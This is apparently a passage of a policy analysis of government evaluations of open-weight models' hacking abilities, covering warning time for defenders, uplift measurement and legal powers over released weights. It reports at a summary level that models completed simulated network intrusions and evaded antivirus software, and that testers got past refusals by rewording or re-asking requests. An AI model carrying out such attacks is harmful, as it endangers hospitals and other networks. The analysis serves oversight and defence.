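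Ten attempts with one success are too few to estimate the model's general success rate precisely. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 45 percent. But even a low rate could be useful to an attacker with many targets. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88 percent.

The implications for a real hospital or factory are less clear, because The Last Ones has no defenders or security software, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers also planted a route for the attacker to find, which a real network may not have. UK AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC to address some of these problems.

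On 8 December UK AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares Moonshot's next model with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network with the minimum protections that official guidance recommends. Every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and network traffic carries cryptographic signatures. According to Faisal, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, and both found ways around the antivirus software.

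In the second range, the model starts outside the network with no passwords and can reach only a vulnerable website. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed all 23 steps in one of ten attempts. Mythos 5 never got past step 21, though the two models did about equally well on average. A successful run with Kimi cost around $42. If failed attempts cost about the same, each of the three successes on the first range cost about $140, counting the failures.

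Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts. The range has no planted route, and security reviewers had found no way in. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably*, UK AISI notes that Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's most capable model, and some closed models are already well ahead of both. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, using attack paths its designers hadn't intended.

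Calling the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 "comparable" is fair but imprecise. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, and two successes with a rate from 3 to 56 percent, so one model could be considerably better than the other without the test showing it. The new ranges also still lack live defenders, incident response and cloud services. A model that can evade antivirus software may still be conspicuous enough for a security team to catch within the hour.

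### Refusals, skilled users and retraining

Whether a model refuses can depend on how the request is worded. When CAISI gave 30 openly malicious requests to GLM-5.2, it refused most of them, even when testers used well-known tricks to get around its training. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the same kind of skill but don't state a malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks either, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in UK AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, mainly when asked to take programs apart, but UK AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

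These results matter less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because users can remove the refusals. CAISI calls its figures a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2. It didn't test versions with the refusals removed, and it didn't train the model further on hacking. UK AISI likewise says it made no special effort to get the best performance from open models and has probably underestimated them slightly.

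Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why retraining would be worth testing. Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the model's offensive abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier explains that the company had measured how well the model could write working exploits and trained it to do worse. UK AISI's December tests measured attacks on networks and left out exploit development, so they don't show whether the reduction worked or how much effort it would take to restore the lost skill. The second question may matter more once anyone can download and retrain the model.

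The institutes also test models without human help. A skilled person could notice that the model is stuck, suggest another approach and let it continue. When GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones, UK AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. A human partner could help a lot with the second problem. The tests may therefore understate how useful a model is to experts, but they may overstate how useful it is to beginners, because the institute's staff have already set up the servers, the scaffold and the tools.

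### How far open models trail closed ones

CAISI compares models that were given different tests using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's charts, a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half of the tasks at some level (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher would solve about 91 percent of them (odds of 10 to 1).

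The method assumes that hacking is a single ability, so a model that writes excellent exploits but plans badly gets one middling score. The score's reliability also depends on the tests used. Kimi K3's score is based only on ExploitBench, so CAISI gives it a wider margin of error.

CAISI then looks for a closed model with a similar score and compares the release dates. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, which puts it about four months behind. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a similar result in July, using the institute's own tests. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than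 a mid-range closed model seven months older. From these results, UK AISI estimated that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found the model to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, and in their own tests simple tricks got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

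Other testers also found a large improvement. Irregular, a security research firm, ran GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

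In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking by six to seven months. This overlaps with UK AISI's range but sits at its upper end. Several things could explain the difference:

- UK AISI's estimate came from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Epoch's from GLM-5.3.
- UK AISI reports separate results for short tasks and ranges, and the range of four to seven months comes largely from the disagreement between them. Epoch combines its evidence into one index.
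- The best closed models improve in jumps. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far ahead of what came before, so an open model just short of them gets compared with something considerably older.
- Developers often publish weights a week or two after the hosted release, so it matters a little which date the estimate starts from.

UK AISI's December result fits its earlier estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and UK AISI concluded that the gap has "broadly held". The abilities that open-weight models gain after that delay are much greater than they were a year ago. Epoch put the lag for AI in general at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, a slight widening over a period when UK AISI saw the gap in hacking narrow. A figure for one field doesn't carry over to another, and UK AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities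 from its cyber results.

### How much warning defenders get

Completing The Last Ones is a convenient milestone for working out warning time, because UK AISI tested both closed and open models on it.

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July, including the one successful attempt in ten. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the weights were public by the end of July.

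Someone who took the April result as a sign of what open models would soon do had 88 to 117 days before 27 July, depending on the day in April, compared with four days for someone who waited for a government assessment of Kimi K3 itself. In four days a hospital can install pending updates and check who has remote access, but it can't replace old equipment or hire anyone.

Those four days existed only because Moonshot held back the weights for 11 days after the hosted release and the institutes finished their assessment in seven. They finished that quickly by running only selected tests, a limit due partly to how the model was hosted. CAISI took 22 days from the release of GLM-5.2 to finish its assessment. At that pace, it would have finished assessing Kimi K3 on 7 August, 11 days after the weights were due.

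| Model | Hosted release | Weights public | Assessment published | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | – | 16 June | 17 July (CAISI) | 31 days after the weights |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Due by 27 July | 23 July (joint) | 4 days before |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About 28 August | 17 September (CAISI) | About 20 days after |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | Due by 4 November | 8 December (UK AISI) | 34 days after, if the weights were on time |

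In three of the four cases, attackers could download the model before the public could read the assessment. Some of the delay comes after testing. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published its assessment on 17 July. Officials may have warned some people privately in the meantime, within legal limits on what they can share.

An interval of 11 to 14 days between hosted release and weights is therefore enough for a quick test and a short warning, if the institutes can start on the first day. The developer can also still delay the weights during that time. Z.ai used its two weeks with GLM-5.3 for safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But the hosted model is already available to paying customers, and safeguards as weak as Kimi K3's won't stop many of them from attempting attacks. The developer can at least see those requests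 and close the account, which it can't do when people run the weights themselves.

Tests of closed models give defenders months of warning instead of days. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind closed ones, tests of today's closed models give a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to download next year. Faisal reports that UK AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. Defenders can't tell from this forecast which model it will be or exactly when it will arrive, and the forecast could be wrong if a developer withholds its weights or successfully reduces the model's dangerous skills.

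### Why benchmark scores are not uplift

All of these tests measure what a model can do by itself, whereas uplift depends on what people do with it. CAISI has written separate guidance on measuring each. Early in 2026 it took comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft about tests that software runs and grades. Its November draft on uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, is still open for comment, so federal agencies have no final guidance from CAISI on how to measure uplift, which many of their decisions depend on.

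In an uplift study, the control group works without the new model, and what the result means depends largely on what those volunteers may use instead. If they may not use AI at all, the study measures how much AI in general helps. If they may use GLM-5.2, it measures how much the new model adds to what anyone can already download, which is closer to what an official deciding on a warning needs to know.

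The researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure, preferably before they see any results. They could use how many volunteers complete the break-in, how many steps they get through, how long they take, or how often they trigger an alarm. The uplift can depend on which they choose. A human expert can complete The Last Ones in about 20 hours without a model, so a model may not make that expert any more likely to succeed. It could still save an enormous amount of time and money, since a run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46 and the expert can do something else meanwhile. A beginner's chance of success might rise much more, or not at all if he can't get the model running.

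A benchmark score doesn't measure any of this. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Comparing a new model with an old one goes some way towards measuring marginal uplift, but no people took part. The six extra steps might be easy for a person to do by hand, or they might be the ones at which most criminals give up.

Uplift studies are difficult because they can need many participants. In the invented example of 100 beginners with a search engine and 100 with a new model, 10 percent of the first group succeeded and 30 percent of the second. By a standard formula, a study needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. But if beginners with an older open model already succeed 28 percent of the time, the new model adds only two percentage points. Detecting that would take about 8,000 people in each group, more than any institute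 will recruit in the 11 days before a company publishes its weights.

For a fast warning, benchmarks and ranges are probably the best available evidence. They can support a statement such as "this model can attack a weakly defended network by itself", but not a prediction that attacks will rise by some percentage. Uplift studies are more useful for checking, perhaps on a few models a year, whether models with high scores make attackers more capable. Biological tests have the same problem, because a model's answers to sensitive questions are a poor guide to what a person could do in a laboratory.

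### Staff, money and computing power

UK AISI has around $80 million a year to CAISI's $10 million, going by the ratio that ABC News reported. Neither seems to publish how many of its staff work on open-weight models, but losing three senior officials to the White House would be serious for a centre of CAISI's size.

The difference in budget shows to some extent in the tests. UK AISI designs its own ranges, which takes experts a long time, and keeps building harder ones as models solve the old ones. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 used no range. It relied on ExploitBench, which came from a university, and on puzzles CAISI adapted from a teaching platform at Arizona State University. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 used both ExploitBench and the British range, so cooperation partly makes up for CAISI's smaller budget.

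The computing for the tests costs little. Ten full-length attempts at The Last Ones with GLM-5.2 would cost around $460 at Z.ai's prices. Having enough suitable chips ready on the day a company releases a model with trillions of parameters, and people who can get the model running properly, is much more expensive.

Early in 2026 NIST published a notice asking which companies could host open-weight models for CAISI, reports Hansen of the trade publication MeriTalk. NIST wanted vendors that could set up newly released models quickly, show that the models were running correctly, and expand capacity fast. Vendors also couldn't keep data from the tests, because it could reveal what the government was looking for. Responses were due by 10 March, and NIST hoped to award a contract by the end of June. It isn't clear whether it did, and in July CAISI was running GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers.

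A host of this kind could shorten the 22 days that CAISI needed for GLM-5.2, but it couldn't help while a model's weights are still private. Between hosted release and weight release, the institutes depend on the developer's service or an agreement to get the weights early. According to Faisal, UK AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro through a programming interface too, although the weights were due more than a month before the institute published.

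The institutes' access to secret intelligence is harder to compare. UK AISI can consult the NCSC, as it did for its new ranges, which should be more realistic because the NCSC knows how real intruders behave. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, and for classified work it has to go through other agencies, some of which it meets in the TRAINS Taskforce. This separation makes CAISI's assessments much easier to publish, because they don't draw on secrets.

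## Legal powers over a model whose weights are public

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a developer to do anything. If one of them confirms that a released model can break into hospital networks, it can tell other officials, ask the developer to cooperate and, if its superiors agree, publish the finding. Other authorities, including the US Commerce Department, the European Commission's AI Office and the Chinese government, do have legal powers over AI companies. But these powers are much less useful once a company has published a model's weights, because people who have downloaded them can run the model without the company.

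| Body | Demand information | Delay a release | Order a takedown | Publish a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No | No | No | Yes, if the Commerce Department and White House allow it |
| UK AISI | No | No | No | Yes, if ministers allow it |
| EU AI Office | Yes | It can restrict supply in the EU | Yes, within the EU | Yes, apart from confidential material |
| US Commerce Department | In export-control inquiries | Possibly, for an American developer | It forced a closed model offline in June 2026; probably not for published weights | Yes |
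| Chinese government | Yes, from Chinese developers | Yes, for Chinese developers | Yes, from Chinese companies and sites | Yes |

### The legal status of the two institutes

CAISI has no statute of its own. It relies on NIST's general authority to study AI and develop voluntary standards, which Congress wrote into law in 2020. It also relies on a list of tasks from the Commerce Secretary, which a later secretary could change. That list, published on the centre's NIST page, includes no power to compel anyone.

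The agreements cover the big American developers. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI give NIST access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. None of these companies made the five open-weight models that the institutes tested in 2026.

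On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a legal basis and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, twice the current budget. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The committee also approved a voluntary NIST programme to track flaws in AI systems.

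Neither bill appears to have become law. A broader AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee vote in late August, when *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported on one congressman's attempt to strengthen it. Lawmakers nearly always pass the annual defence bill and often attach unrelated measures to it. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A later text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December and still had to pass both chambers, so it had not given CAISI a legal basis either. A statute would make the centre harder for a future secretary to abolish, but it would not necessarily give the centre any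 power over developers.

UK AISI is in much the same position. It is part of a government department, with no separate legal existence. In July 2024 the British government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament doesn't seem to have passed any. The institute still tests unreleased models only because their developers let it.

The institutes' joint work on Kimi K3 shows how little they can do about a release. They published their assessment four days before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights, and Moonshot released them anyway. The institutes could have asked Moonshot to wait, or asked Hugging Face not to host the files, but either company could have refused.

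### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the closest thing the United States has to a review before release. Other parts of the order deal with CISA and a clearinghouse for software flaws.

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and defence officials. CAISI is not on that list, although the order gives NIST, its parent agency, a say in the design of the system. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so helping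 people make pathogens would not qualify a model.

Developers can't opt out of this step. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order also lets officials decide when to share an assessment with the developer.

Developers can refuse to give the government access. Under the text in the Federal Register, they may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release may come some time later. The developer and the government choose the partners together. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

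Section 3 ends by ruling out its use to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. So the NSA can decide that a model is dangerous, but the section gives nobody the power to stop its release.

But the clause limits only section 3, and the government soon used other means. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that later in June officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An American company that considers refusing a voluntary review has to take the possibility of such measures into account, while a Chinese company has much less reason to fear them.

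The Congressional Research Service said the voluntary system could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. The order also provides no new money. The administration has kept to voluntary arrangements since then. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

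### Why the framework leaves out open models

Officials briefed companies on the resulting framework on 4 August. The White House has not published it, so outsiders know it only through people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that only closed models can count as covered frontier models, and only if they are among the most advanced and could threaten national security. The framework doesn't make clear how advanced or how threatening a model has to be. Under one provision, nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them.

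During the 30 days, the government must keep any model covered by the framework in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials from several agencies review the model, and they encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product.

One argument for leaving open models out of Trump's AI framework is that it depends on cooperation, which Chinese companies have little reason to offer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He described the framework as a way to work with developers before release and said that limits on the use of Chinese models were a separate fight. The framework would be of no use after release, because nobody can recall the copies.

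According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, argued in July that the push against open models mainly helps a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic. Security teams also have reason to want open models, because a vendor can't switch off a copy that they run on machines they control. Anthropic's customers lost two models overnight in June, when the company switched them off because of the Commerce Department's order.

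In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) takes the opposite view. He points out that the exclusion seems to cover American open models too, such as those from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI. This is a strong point, because these companies are within reach of the US government and can still hold back a model whose weights they haven't published. Because a release can't be undone, there is good reason to give up on restrictions afterwards, but also to examine the model first. A 30-day review would give agencies and selected defenders more time than they had with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, whose weights were published 11 to 14 days after the hosted release.

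Critics disagree about whom the exclusion helps. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Some companies that work with open weights told Fortune (2026) that customers might instead prefer closed models with apparent government approval. The effect probably depends on whether buyers see the review as a burden or a seal of quality, which they can't easily judge because the framework is unpublished.

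The exclusion probably makes little difference for Chinese models. Moonshot and Z.ai were unlikely to give the US government their models a month early, and CAISI can test the models once they are available. The NSA can presumably also run its benchmark on downloaded weights, though a hospital couldn't read the classified result. The exclusion is harder to defend for American open models, because a voluntary review could not block their release and would give defenders time to prepare. The harm is limited for now because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but a single release from an American company could change that.

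At the same August meeting, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. They don't appear to have announced an extension since.

### The order to stop publishing

Even when nobody has the power to act against a model, a test result can help defenders if they can read it. But on 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that White House officials had told CAISI earlier that month to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, and CAISI was to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological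 weapons. Some people in the administration thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's earlier reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

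CAISI resumed publishing three weeks later, with a report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July and the assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. The first two came out before the framework's 1 August deadline, so the pause did not last until the administration had finished the framework.

All three reports are about Chinese open-weight models. The most likely explanation is that officials exempted such models from the pause, or lifted it for them, while still holding back reviews of American models. This would make political sense, since reports that Chinese models are behind American ones suit the administration, and reports on American models rely on access that the companies gave voluntarily. It would also make legal sense, because CAISI can download an open-weight model without promising anyone confidentiality. But no official seems to have explained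 the change, and outsiders couldn't tell if officials had instead approved each report individually.

CAISI doesn't seem free to publish everything about Chinese models either. Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in a 13 August letter to the Commerce Department that the centre was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. He also asked why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and why the White House had ousted two of its leaders.

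Delays in publishing began before the June order. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. The same official cites the Kimi K3 assessment as evidence that the government can publish within days when it has clear direction. Defenders waiting for a warning can't tell whether testers found nothing or their superiors are still deciding what to do with the results.

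If the pause still applies to American closed models, it also affects warnings about open ones, because a report on a closed model can give defenders months of warning before open models match its capabilities. Some of this information is still published. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 included scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview as comparisons, and UK AISI continues to publish its own results on closed models. But defenders learn much less from comparison scores in a report on a Chinese model than from a full assessment, and the scores usually come out later.

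### The planned move to the White House

The Information reported on 12 October on a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would work under Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' account of the story, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leadership closer to AI decision-makers.

The move would partly formalise White House control of the centre that had begun earlier. According to the same story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI about six months before, in spring 2026. That helps explain how Cairncross, who doesn't work for the Commerce Department, could tell the centre in June to stop publishing.

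It would not give CAISI new legal powers. Kratsios and Cairncross advise the president and coordinate agencies, and neither can order a company to hand over a model or delay its release. They could get a finding to the president, the NSA or CISA sooner, which could matter when a company is days from publishing the weights. They could also hold back a public report more easily.

Also in October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. With an intelligence chief in that role, agencies may share findings with one another more readily but may well publish fewer of them. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department seems to have confirmed whether the three officials moved. Meanwhile, CAISI continued its work on testing methods, including its November draft on uplift.

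### The European Union

The EU's AI Office has many of the powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the Commission, acting through the office, to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and require access through a programming interface or to the source code. If it then has serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's supply, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

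The Act exempts providers of some open models from preparing certain technical documentation and from appointing a representative in the EU, but they still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a model must have downloadable weights and a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it freely. Under the Commission's guidelines, a ban on commercial use or a cap on the number of users disqualifies the model.

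The exemption ends when a model presents systemic risk. The Act presumes this for models above its computing threshold, but the Commission can also designate a smaller model, such as DeepSeek-V3, based on its capabilities. An open-weight model that turns out to be good at hacking could therefore lose its exemption after release.

A "qualified alert" can start this process. The Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. The panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board, which has a representative from every member state, and may use its powers to investigate.

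This alert comes closer to an official capability warning than anything in US law. The experts can issue it before any harm occurs, they don't work for the developer, and the alert reaches all 27 governments through the Board. But the Act doesn't require the AI Office to tell hospitals or software maintainers, or to act on the alert, although the office would find it awkward to ignore its own experts.

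If the panel sent an alert about an open-weight model a month after its release and the Commission ordered a withdrawal, the provider would have to stop offering the model in the EU. European companies would probably drop it, and hosting sites might block European downloads. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as an attempt to have it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. None of these works on a file that a criminal has copied to his own server. A Chinese developer with no office or customers in Europe might also ignore the order and any fine.

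The threat of a fine is more useful before release, at least against companies that want European customers. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval for a release, but a provider that fears a fine may test its model more carefully or delay publishing the weights.

### Export controls

The US government's most drastic action against an AI model so far relied on export law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered the closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied to every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own staff. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had bypassed the safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't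 separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the authority to do this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis "plausible". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. It argues that a person who prompts the model and gets an answer never sees the weights or the source code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has "released" its technology to them. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Mayer Brown points to a bill in Congress that would give the department this power. A customer with employees in Canada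 sued a week before the department lifted the controls.

The order worked, whatever its legal merits, because Anthropic had the only copies of its models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that "lives in one place". On 16 June, while Anthropic's models were offline, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, and the Commerce Department had no comparable way to stop people from using it.

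Published weights are also much harder to control legally. US export rules don't cover software that is already public, an exception that Harvard Law Review connects with constitutional protection of free speech. The consultancy inno3's *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)* describes this exception as solid in general but unclear for AI. The only US rule written specifically for model weights excluded open ones. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, introduced controls on the weights of what its notice called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

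If an American company were about to publish a model that CAISI had found dangerous, the department might have a better legal argument than it had against Anthropic in June. Handing someone a weights file is a much more obvious transfer of technology than answering a prompt, and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release under the rules. The company could reply that publishing is protected speech, and it isn't clear who would win. The argument would have little practical value once the weights were online.

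The department can also put foreign companies on its Entity List, which bars people from sending them American technology without a licence. Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) that the administration "seems certain" to add some Chinese technology companies. A listing can make it harder for a company to buy chips and train its next model, but it doesn't in itself stop Americans from downloading a model the company gives away. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, when it was called Zhipu. It has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, an American company's website.

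### Procurement bans and supply-chain rules

Governments can refuse to use a model. Texas and Australia, for example, barred DeepSeek's products from government devices in early 2025. The US government can also exclude suppliers it considers a security risk. According to Gizmodo, the Pentagon used such a power against Anthropic in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose".

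Supply-chain rules can also apply to private companies. Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries, including China. In 2024 it used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software and, from a later date, from updating it. People who already had the software could legally keep using it. A similar ban on Chinese AI models could stop American cloud companies from hosting them, but it is less clear whether it could cover a free download with no seller.

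Axios reports that in 2025 the administration discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The NSA and the National Cyber Director's office also considered an advisory to discourage the use of Chinese models. In August, Axios judged the question of how to deal with these models "far from resolved".

All these measures are meant to protect the people who use a model, so they make sense against a hidden backdoor, a data leak or dependence on a Chinese supplier. But a capability warning concerns the people those users might attack. If an American hospital stops using Kimi K3, it is no safer from a criminal who uses Kimi K3 against it, and it may have given up a cheap tool for checking its own systems. A procurement ban is therefore unlikely to reduce the danger much when a model's hacking ability has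 been confirmed.

Sanctions law lets the president restrict many dealings with foreigners, but it exempts "informational materials". Courts relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok, and the publisher of a free weights file could try the same argument.

### China's powers over its own developers

The Chinese government has the most direct power over the models the institutes have been warning about. It reviews generative AI services before companies offer them to the public in China, and it can pressure a company without a published rule. If it told Moonshot or Z.ai to hold back a model's weights, the company would almost certainly obey.

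China may also use export law to control the release of open-weight models. In July, Uren reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including these models. If the restrictions covered publication, a developer might need permission before putting a new model's weights online.

Export controls can't do much about weights that people already have. The Chinese government could order Chinese websites to delete a model and its developer to remove it from Hugging Face. This would make the model harder to find for a while, but copies in other countries would remain.

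A foreign warning could therefore achieve the most if it reached the Chinese government or the developer in the 11 to 14 days when customers can use the hosted model but can't yet download the weights. There doesn't seem to be a regular channel for such warnings. China is not a member of the International Network through which the United States, Britain and others share testing methods. A Chinese official might also suspect that an American warning about a successful Chinese model was an attempt to hold back a competitor. A joint assessment with published methods, such as the one of Kimi K3, is probably more persuasive than a private claim, because Chinese testers can repeat at least some of the tests.

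### Prosecuting people who misuse a copy

Criminal law still applies after the weights have spread, because it covers what people do with them. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether the intruder uses a closed model, an open one or none. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers or commit further crimes once inside.

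Prosecutors can charge an attacker without showing that the model was dangerous, or even identifying it. But they can usually act only once someone has attempted or carried out an attack, and many attackers work for a foreign government or live in countries that won't extradite them. The victim's network needs protection well before any prosecution.

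## What CISA can order, publish and share

CISA can order federal civilian agencies to repair or disconnect vulnerable systems. It can only advise everyone else, including hospitals, power companies and state governments, though it will scan their networks if they ask and may contact them about a specific problem. Most of its tools depend on a named flaw, signs of an attack or a known victim. A finding that a new open-weight model is good at hacking includes none of these, so CISA has to connect the finding to particular flaws or give only general advice.

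| Tool | Legal basis | Who has to act | What CISA needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
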